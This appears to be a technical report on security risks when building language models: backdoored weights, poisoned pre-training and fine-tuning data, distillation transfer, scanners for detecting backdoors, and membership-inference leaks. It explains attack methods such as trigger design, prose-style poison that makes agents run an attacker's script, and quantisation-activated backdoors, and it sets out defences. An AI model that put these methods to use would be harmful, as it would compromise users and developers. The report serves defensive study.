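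The researchers then trained some of these models to ignore the second trigger and carry out the user's task. The original backdoor's success rate dropped below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead taught the model to point out the trigger and refuse the malicious action, it dropped that far in 14 of 18. These results are encouraging, but they come from a special procedure that few teams would think to apply, and they offer little evidence about fine-tuning on ordinary clean data. Attackers can also make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When the researchers planted two to four together, adding another erased only about 36% of them.

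An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive the victim's fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests this with two rounds of fine-tuning, first on clean data from the task in which the attacker hid the backdoor, then on programming and mathematics. Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker can align the weight changes that the backdoor needs with those that ordinary tasks produce. Clean training is then less likely to remove the backdoor.

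Some published attacks work less well on newer models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a selection of them under the same conditions. Weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were less effective on modern open ones. A backdoor meant to spread from one language to others, which earlier work had reported as nearly perfect on larger models, failed completely on models with one to four billion parameters. Lazarus, published six months later, shows that weight editing can still work on at least one recent model. A high or low success rate on one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

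### Backdoors that wake when the user changes the model

Besides failing to remove a backdoor, fine-tuning can activate one. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied harmful behaviour that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. The attacker wants the model to behave well with the parent's weights, θ₀, and badly with the fine-tuned weights, θ₀ + Δ. A team that tests the parent thoroughly before fine-tuning it will not find the harmful behaviour, because it is not there yet.

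Δ depends on the victim's data, which the attacker normally cannot see. *All-in-One* (2026) tested whether harmless fine-tuning would trigger its attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, although the attack was not designed for that. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, did trigger it. After 100 steps the success rate was 71% for a version of the attack that injected chosen content and 93% for a version that activated a backdoor, and it was still high after 1,500 steps. With CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, the content version never activated, while the backdoor version reached 14% after 200 steps and fell back to zero by 400. The paper leaves open which kinds of data reliably trigger the attack, so a team cannot yet choose its data to avoid it.

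Compression can have the same effect. To run a large model on cheaper hardware, developers often quantise it, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore choose exact weights that make the model behave well before rounding and badly afterwards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues have shown that such attacks are possible. The publisher's full-precision file then passes its tests, and the user creates the harmful version by compressing it.

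Teams should therefore test the model they will deploy, after the last round of fine-tuning and compression. This will catch newly activated behaviour (such as inserted advertising) that appears on ordinary inputs, but it won't catch an activated backdoor that still needs a specific trigger in the input.

### What ten poisoned examples can do

Making a backdoored model is cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, trained an open-weight model on poisoned examples. According to Digital Trends, which cites a report in The Register, she first made a model switch its JavaScript conventions even when told not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and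 cost under $100. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* reports that she said on social media she had made a proper backdoor.

This demonstration shows that the attack is possible and makes it hard to argue that cost will keep attackers away. It does not show how often ten examples would work on other models, or if they were mixed into a much larger clean dataset. The press accounts describe no attempt to remove the behaviour by further training, and Digital Trends does not mention a trigger. If the model wrote vulnerable code in response to every request, an ordinary code scanner could find the problem in a sample of its output, and the behaviour would not be a backdoor in the strict sense.

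Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, an attack's success depended heavily on the particular model and did not rise or fall steadily with size.

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* offers some evidence that the method works across models. He used a single LoRA adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different architectures, and the models otherwise still behaved normally. This too is a company's own demonstration. Both cases mainly concern people who download a stranger's modified version of a model. Neither researcher had to tamper with the original maker's files or showed that an outsider could do so.

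### Searching for a backdoor

A checker can test an image classifier with ten classes for a backdoor by computing, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. A language model has no such short list of outputs, and searching every combination of tokens for the trigger would take far too long.

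Some methods narrow the search for a backdoor by assuming something about its behaviour. BAIT assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text, and ICLScan requires the checker to know what the backdoor does. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried them on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT detected about 77% and ICLScan about 42%. They say both methods performed worse than originally reported, but they developed a rival method themselves.

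Another approach is to inspect the model's activations, the values its neurons compute while it processes an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers could separate triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly by their activations. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. These methods also usually need examples of triggered prompts, which a team checking an unfamiliar model would not have unless it already knew about the backdoor.

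Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, needs neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. It takes advantage of the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples from their training:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these repeat poisoned training examples, trigger included.
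2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs and treats them as candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of harmless questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the answers enough.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor (88%) and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. It found all 12 fixed-sentence backdoors in Phi-4-mini but only four of six in a small distilled version of Qwen. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

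Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, 13 clean results in a row would occur about one time in 18. A rate of 1% would also be consistent with the result, and would produce about 30,000 false alarms on a hub with three million models. False alarms matter much less to a team checking one parent model, which can investigate a single alarm or choose another model.

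The misses matter more to that team, and the 88% applies only to the kinds of backdoor tested. The researchers worked mainly with fixed triggers in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on such a backdoor, which responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The check tested the scanner's premise with simpler sampling than the full scanner uses, but it suggests that there could be very little for the scanner to find when a backdoor has no fixed wording.

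If a trusted original exists, the team can compare its weights with those of the model they plan to use. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads small changes across the network, whereas a Lazarus-style edit makes large changes to a few sets of weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objected in ITPro's report that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits does not prove the method would work against an attacker who designs edits to evade it. Comparison is also much less effective against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because those changes can be as diffuse as legitimate ones. It cannot help if the original maker's weights already contain the backdoor.

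Since no check can prove a model clean, a team also has to limit what a backdoor could do. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated environments, restricting their outgoing network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. These measures also apply to hosted models, whose weights customers cannot scan.

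### How the routes compare

Training from scratch carries the least risk of an inherited backdoor, because random starting weights contain none. The team can still introduce one through poisoned data or by training on the outputs of a backdoored model. An intruder who gains access to the team's stored weights could also edit them to add one, which is another reason to sign checkpoints.

A model that comes directly from a reputable maker is next, whether the team downloads it or uses a hosted version. The team, and everyone else, can scan a downloaded model. A customer who uses the hosted version cannot receive a tampered copy from a third party, but has to rely on the supplier's checks. Neither advantage is clearly larger, and the maker's reputation and security probably matter more than whether the model is downloaded or hosted.

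Fine-tuning such a model ranks about the same, or slightly below. The extra training may weaken a backdoor in the parent model, leave it intact or activate a dormant one, and an attacker could also plant something in the task data. A team should not count its own fine-tuning as a security measure. The riskiest choice is a version already fine-tuned by someone unknown, or an adapter from such a source. It adds another party to trust, and the demonstrations by Paxton-Fear and Mada suggest that party would need to do very little to compromise the model.

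None of the work described here reports a case in which backdoored weights harmed a real deployment. Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments, and Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when it announced the technique. The lack of reported cases is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware, because a backdoor that inserts a flaw into a program can look like a mistake by the model. But attackers have easier options than training a backdoored model. The people behind the fake Qwen2 and Privacy Filter repositories used a script to put malicious code on their victims' machines.

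## Poisoned training data and the training pipeline

A team that trains its model from scratch inherits no backdoor from a parent model, but it still faces supply-chain risk because it is responsible for every document, label, library and machine used in training.

### How an attacker gets into web-scale data

Nobody can check billions of web pages or images by hand before training a model on them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two attacks that guarantee that an attacker's examples are included in a web-scale dataset, and studied their feasibility on ten popular datasets.

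Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Publishers of image collections often release only the list, for reasons of cost, privacy and law, and each developer later downloads the images from the original sites. By then, some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy them and put different images at the same addresses, so the developer receives images the publisher never saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that about $60 is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

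Frontrunning works on datasets built by copying a site such as Wikipedia at a predictable time. The attacker edits a page just before it is copied. Moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but the dataset keeps the bad version.

Both attacks have practical defences. A publisher can list a hash for each image so that the download program rejects any that have changed, and Carlini and colleagues supplied the code for this to the most popular downloader. To counter frontrunning, the people who copy the site can visit its pages in random order, or wait and apply the moderators' corrections. Neither defence stops someone from posting poisoned text on an ordinary website for a crawler to find. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

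### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be safer, because the attacker would have to plant more documents as the dataset grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

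The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models also saw much more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

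Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured its effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 corresponds to noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

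The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the standard datasets for the smallest and largest models.

| | 600-million-weight model | 13-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| **Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents** | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| **Documents needed to reach a 0.1% share** | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

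In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both models. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, the larger model would have taken about 22 times as many documents as the smaller one. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data. Clean documents also do little to counteract the poisoned ones, since they hardly ever contain the trigger.

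An attacker could easily plant 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's group that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The researchers added it to Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming training from a published copy of the model saved halfway through. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

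The poisoned share of the training data does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text and found that it roughly follows C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. This kind of damage shrinks as the poison is diluted, and it is much easier to notice because it shows up in ordinary tests.

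### Whether the poison survives the rest of training

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and the behaviour does limited harm. Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour in its summary. The main experiments also stopped after pre-training, before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

When Souly and colleagues imitated those rounds, the German backdoor mostly disappeared. But they trained on counterexamples, which a developer is unlikely to have without knowing what the attacker planted. The clean-up described earlier has the same limitation.

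A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through a complete training process. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a computer by training it with example answers, human preferences between answers, and rewards for completing tasks, and all of this later data was clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script whenever it encountered the trigger.

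The researchers wrote some of the poisoned documents as mock conversations in which an assistant ran the malicious command. Others were ordinary prose stating when the command was required, such as a note on a software change saying that files in a certain folder now needed it. The prose documents worked far better. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model ran the command for 92.7% of prompts with the prose documents and 3.2% with the mock conversations. The smaller models reached 51.9% and 13.1% with the prose documents. A trigger made of rare punctuation worked for only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest model.

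These figures count a prompt as a success if the command appears in any of 32 attempts, so they overstate the danger of a single request. They are a better measure of the risk from an attacker who can wait for many people to use the agent. The attacker also doesn't have to deliver a path trigger, because the victim's own files supply it. General test scores did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

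A backdoor that has to survive later training and produce an exact command probably needs many more poisoned documents than the 250 that were enough for one that produces gibberish. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% share of poisoned data came to about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many. When they cut this to 2,500, the punctuation trigger still worked, but on only 1.4% of prompts and in a single training run. They did not try the more effective path trigger at such low levels, so the number it needs is unknown. Still, a language model can write thousands of short documents cheaply, and Hu and colleagues used one to write theirs.

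The attack grew stronger with model size, but 4 billion weights is small by current standards. Nobody has published a similar test on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset is about as hard as poisoning a pre-training one, even though the fine-tuning dataset is much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of which trained it to switch to German after a trigger. For all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

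In another test, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and fitted a curve to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. If n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only about three more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit just as well, so the curve describes only the sizes they tested.

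Other attacks on fine-tuning data show a similar pattern. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied poisoning that makes a model reveal its training examples, and found that 100 poisoned examples worked about as well in a set of 10,000 as in one of 2,500.

A smaller dataset does help the defender. One person can read 5,000 short examples in about 42 hours, at 30 seconds each. Spot checks are also far more useful. If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 500 has about a 99% chance of including at least one. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden in the 260-billion-token dataset, and the average document has 1,000 tokens, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of including one. The reader still has to recognise the poison, which is easy if it is gibberish but hard if it is a plausible technical note.

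The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the training settings. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when they cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to a sixteenth. However, a lower learning rate also slows learning of the real task.

Getting poisoned data into a private dataset is usually harder than posting it on the web. An attacker might work for a labelling contractor, but Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less well. A team that retrains its model on users' messages or ratings makes poisoning easy, because anyone with an account can contribute. NCSC gives the example of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. NCSC advises teams to treat a retrained model as a new one and test it accordingly.

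### Data written by another model

Training on another model's outputs is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from text that a teacher model writes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to the 2026 paper *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes named cats when asked about its favourite animal.

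The effect requires the teacher and the student to share a starting model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start from weights θ₀, and training then moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs change with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst neither towards nor away from them. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer holds.

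A team could meet this condition without realising it, for example by fine-tuning an open-weight model on data from someone else's modified version of the same model. Removing every mention of the unwanted trait from the text does not prevent the transfer, and adding clean data may not either. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. However, the 2026 study found that this depended on the kind of clean data. Student models learned to answer in German when the mixture included clean number sequences, but never did so when the researchers replaced all of those sequences with ordinary instructions.

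It is less clear that a backdoor can pass through unrelated text. In the 2026 study *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, number sequences carried over knowledge associated with a benchmark, but not a backdoor that made the model refuse requests. The title of the paper that describes the cat experiment also attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. If so, the effect mainly concerns teams that train adapters, a common way to fine-tune large models.

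A backdoor in a teacher model can pass to a student through distillation, but an ordinary one usually doesn't, because its trigger hardly ever appears in the text the student learns from. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri and colleagues (2025) got around this by building a trigger from several words that are common individually but rare together. The complete trigger is unlikely to come up in a test of the teacher, but its parts appear often enough in the distillation data to pass the behaviour on. They transferred two backdoors to students through clean datasets, one that bypassed safety training and one that made the model answer in French. Transfer was usually strongest when the attacker had correctly guessed which dataset the student's developer would use, but the safety backdoor also transferred in almost all the other cases.

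Subliminal learning should not affect a model trained from random weights, because it shares no starting point with an outside teacher model. It could still occur later if the team uses a modified copy of its own model to write training data for the next version. De Muri and colleagues' method does not obviously require shared starting weights, so a team that trains from scratch on another model's answers should list that model as a supplier and vet it as carefully as it would a parent model.

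### What a from-scratch developer gains, and has to protect

If someone reports a malicious website or a trigger phrase, a developer who holds all the training data can search it, count the affected documents, delete them and train again, which the user of a parent model cannot do. This may take an afternoon for a small classifier, but for a large language model it could cost as much as the original training run, so the developer may choose to keep the model without knowing whether it was poisoned.

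Going back to an earlier version takes less work than starting over, if the records are good enough. NCSC recommends version control for both datasets and models, with a log of who changed what and a review before each change. Restoring an old dataset is simple, but restoring an old checkpoint only helps if it was saved before the model trained on any poisoned data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, the model will have trained on about 125 of them by the halfway checkpoint. The developer therefore needs to know what the data contained and the order in which it was used.

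Filtering the data before training can fail even when it removes most of the poison. If a backdoor needs only 250 poisoned documents and an attacker plants 2,500, a filter that catches 90% of them still leaves enough. Poison written as ordinary prose also has no fixed format for a filter to look for. NCSC recommends using untrusted data only as a last resort, because researchers have mainly tested the methods for finding poisoned examples in academic settings.

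The team also has to protect the pipeline that turns data into a model. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that anyone who can write to the data storage can make subtle changes to the training data, and that a flaw in a web crawler or cleaning tool can compromise a dataset before training starts. An intruder can also change the training settings. For example, a developer might draw 80% of the training text from highly trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. If an intruder raises the forum share to 20%, any poisoned forum posts will appear four times as often in training, even though no documents were added. The coalition advises developers to keep a cryptographic record of these proportions so that they can detect changes.

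Labellers are insiders in this sense, even if they work for a contractor. NCSC suggests vetting them according to the harm that wrong labels could cause or, if that isn't practical, dividing the dataset so that no one has access to all of it. Dividing the data is a weak defence on its own if attacks on labels need as few examples as the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A labeller with a tenth of 10,000 examples could still alter 1,000. Giving each item to two randomly chosen people, and checking the items they disagree on, would catch most of the labels that one dishonest labeller altered.

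To protect the finished weights and any private data used to train them, NCSC recommends giving people access only to what they need, logging what they do and, where necessary, requiring two people to approve a change. This advice applies whether the team owns its computers or rents them from a cloud company. NCSC also warns that starting work in a loosely secured research environment can leave weaknesses in the product that are hard to remove later.

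### Fully open models as a middle course

A fully open model offers some of the same control without the cost of a full training run. Pythia's developers published their code, data, intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training program. Souly and colleagues used these to resume training partway through and add poison. A team that discovers poison in the published data could remove the poisoned documents and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them. With an ordinary open-weight model, the team would have to wait for the maker to do this.

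Searching the published data is most useful when a team knows what to look for, but it can still fail. Hu and colleagues cite research in which the trigger never appeared explicitly in the poisoned data, so a search for it would find nothing. Attackers can also use the published data to learn which websites the developer is likely to collect again for the next version. If the developer published only web addresses, a team that downloads the data today may get different content from what the model was trained on, which makes split-view poisoning possible again. A team that wants to check or repeat the training should therefore look for a model whose developer has published the data files themselves, with their hashes.

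## Data leaks: what each route exposes, and to whom

The route a team chooses determines how its private data can leak, and to whom. Suppose a hospital wants a tool to summarise patients' notes. If it uses a hosted model, the supplier would receive every note the tool processes. If it trains a model on its notes, an intruder might reach the folder where it keeps them, and a stranger might recover some of them by questioning the finished model.

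| | Hosted model, unchanged | Open-weight model, unchanged | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data sent to a model supplier** | Every prompt and attached document | None, if the team runs the model itself | None, if the team runs the model itself | None |
| **Private data held for training** | None | None | Task dataset and its copies | Whole training set and its copies |
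| **Data recoverable from the weights** | Supplier's training data, including prompts if it trains on them | Maker's pre-training data | Team's task data and maker's pre-training data | Team's training data |

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model through its API exposes task data to the supplier in three ways: the supplier receives the data, stores it and keeps the weights trained on it.

### Data sent to a supplier and data held for training

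Encryption protects a prompt on its way to a hosted model, but the supplier's servers normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The contract and the supplier's discipline then determine how long the supplier keeps a copy, which employees and subcontractors can read it, and whether it is used to train later models. Customers can negotiate these terms but can seldom check that the supplier follows them.

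Sometimes a supplier cannot keep its promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would normally have deleted. The order covered API customers except those with a zero-retention agreement, and it stayed in force for more than four months. A promise to delete data after 30 days is therefore weaker than an agreement never to store it.

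Daily use can expose more records than training would. If the hospital sends 200 notes a day to a hosted model, it sends 73,000 a year, whereas it might use 5,000 to fine-tune a model on its own machines. It can remove names and dates before sending the notes, for instance by running OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter locally. But a rare diagnosis and the name of a small town may together still identify someone.

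A team that trains a model makes extra copies of its private data, including cleaned and labelled versions, backups and samples in the training logs. These copies are often less well protected than the original records. Intruders also look for datasets, as they did in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The team will need the data again to repair the model later, so the practical compromise is to keep one encrypted master copy and delete the rest.

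### Membership inference as a game

Training data can also leak through the model itself, to someone who never gets near the team's storage. Membership inference reveals the least, since the attacker already has a record and learns only whether the developer trained on it. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, set it out as a game:

1. The developer picks a training set at random from a larger pool of records and trains a model on it.
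2. The developer tosses a coin. On heads, they take a record from the training set. On tails, they take one from the rest of the pool.
3. The attacker receives the record and queries the model, which returns confidence scores as well as answers.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell, and wins if the guess is right.

If a record is equally likely to have been in the training set or not, an attacker who learns nothing from the model guesses correctly half the time. Most attacks compute a score, such as how well the model predicts the record, and guess that the record was in the training set if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the records that were in the training set (the true-positive rate) but also wrongly flags more of those that were not (the false-positive rate).

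Researchers usually report an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because an average over all records can be misleading. Suppose an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 patients with certainty and guesses about everyone else. It wins about 50.3% of games, which looks harmless even though ten people have lost their privacy. An average can also make an attack look too strong. In one test by Wen and colleagues, an attack had an AUC of 86%, meaning that a random member scored higher than a random non-member 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the attack caught only 4.9% of members.

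Even a 1% false-positive rate can make an attack unreliable. If an attacker tests 100,000 residents of a city, 1,000 of whom are in the dataset, an attack that catches 99% of members will flag 990 people correctly and 990 wrongly. An attacker who already has reason to suspect that a particular person is in the dataset does much better, because the starting odds are higher.

### Why small private datasets are at risk

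A model memorises a passage when it stores its wording and not just the general pattern. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, count a passage from the fine-tuning data as memorised if some prompt makes the model generate it with high probability. Extracting a memorised passage is a more serious leak than membership inference, because the attacker obtains text they did not have.

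Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, and memorizing an unusual example does this as effectively as learning a general rule. During pre-training on billions of documents, a model typically processes a given web page only once or a few times, and the page's effect mixes with that of all the other documents. A patient's note in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 might be processed ten times. This is why membership inference often fails on the pre-training data of large language models but works on fine-tuning data, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) explains.

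Repetition inside the dataset has much the same effect as extra passes over it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction increases sharply as sensitive information appears more often in the fine-tuning data. The number of repeats at which this starts varies substantially between models and even between training runs, so a team can't treat any particular number as safe. Removing duplicate documents helps, but a customer's address may still appear in dozens of different emails.

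A model trained from scratch on the same 5,000 notes can memorise them too. The attacker has no public parent model to compare it with, but can train similar models on similar data and compare it with those, which takes more work.

Fine-tuning can also expose data that belongs to someone else. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API to weaken its safety training. The altered model then produced pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training. The researcher was trying to cause this, and a team fine-tuning for an ordinary task may see much less of it. Still, if the parent model has memorised strangers' phone numbers, the team's product might reveal them.

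### Full fine-tuning and adapters compared

Ilić and colleagues' attack compares a fine-tuned model with its public parent. The attacker gives both models the same passage, records the probability each assigns to every correct token, and keeps only the positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong. The score is the total increase in log-probability from the parent to the fine-tuned model at those positions, divided by the total decrease. A high score suggests that the passage was in the training data.

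The wrong guesses are informative because training leaves its clearest mark on the details that are hardest to predict. Each training step raises the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. For an easy word with p = 0.95, 1 − p is 0.05. For a surname or an unusual dosage with p = 0.02, it is 0.98. In private records, these hard-to-predict details are often the sensitive ones.

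Ilić and colleagues used news articles to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on three models. The table gives the share of training passages that the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate. Random guessing would identify 1%.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 (124 million weights)** | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion)** | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| **Llama-2 (7 billion)** | 99.0% | 17.6% |

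The adapter reduced the leak at every model size, but by less in larger ones, and 7 billion weights is small by current standards. Its benefit also depends on the data. On a different collection of news stories, the attack identified 46.7% of the passages used to train a Llama-2 adapter. The researchers tried only one adapter setting, so these figures are only a rough guide to adapters in general.

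Training for a single pass does not solve the problem. In a smaller test with full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL, the attack identified 54.1% of members after one pass and 90.2% after three.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) also found that adapters leak. It tested fifteen membership-inference attacks on models with LoRA adapters. After three training passes over a set of medical exam questions, the strongest attack on Llama-2 reached an AUC of 0.689, which rose to 0.775 when the model was compared with its parent, the version from before fine-tuning. After ten passes, some attacks came close to 1.0. When a team fine-tunes a well-known model on private data, attackers can download the parent and make the same comparison.

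Adapters look safest when judged by how much the model copies its training data. Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When every training example appeared 20 times, the paraphrase rate passed 50% for the fully fine-tuned model but stayed near zero for the adapter. The fully fine-tuned model did slightly better on the task.

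However, Wang and Li's attacker started from an almost empty prompt, and other attacks have recovered personal information from models with adapters. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports 849 recovered items, 165 of them distinct, from a one-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA. An adapter with eight times as many trainable weights also leaked 849 items, of which 199 were distinct. An adapter is still a sensible default for private data, but a team should not assume that a published one reveals nothing.

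The risk of a leak also depends on how much the team lets outsiders see. The attack by Ilić and colleagues needs the probability of each token, and Ran and colleagues assumed the attacker had the full weights. A team can block both attacks as designed by keeping the weights private and returning only text, but outsiders could still prompt the model for memorised passages.

### Parent models built to leak

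All these measurements assume that the parent model's publisher is honest. An attacker who publishes the parent can prepare it to leak more of the data that a victim later uses to fine-tune it.

*PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes a fine-tuned model more likely to leak its training data by changing where the victim's training starts. The attacker trains GPT-2 on data similar to the victim's and uploads the result. Because this model has already learned the subject, it starts memorising individual records sooner when the victim trains it. If the victim stops training when the model reaches a certain quality, rather than after a fixed number of passes, the attacker instead scales down some of the weights so that the model starts off worse and needs more passes over the private data.

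For victims who trained adapters on medical abstracts, the true-positive rate rose from 0.52% with an ordinary parent to 68.33% with the prepared one, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Full fine-tuning of the ordinary parent gave 73.04%, so the prepared parent removed most of the adapter's protection. On a set of company emails, the rate rose only from 0.30% to 2.40%.

The prepared parent also performed better, so the victim would have had little reason to complain. After fine-tuning, its perplexity on the medical abstracts was 15.93, against 18.71 for the untampered one. But the attacker needs plenty of data like the victim's and must be able to read the finished model's loss on any text, which many public chatbots would not provide.

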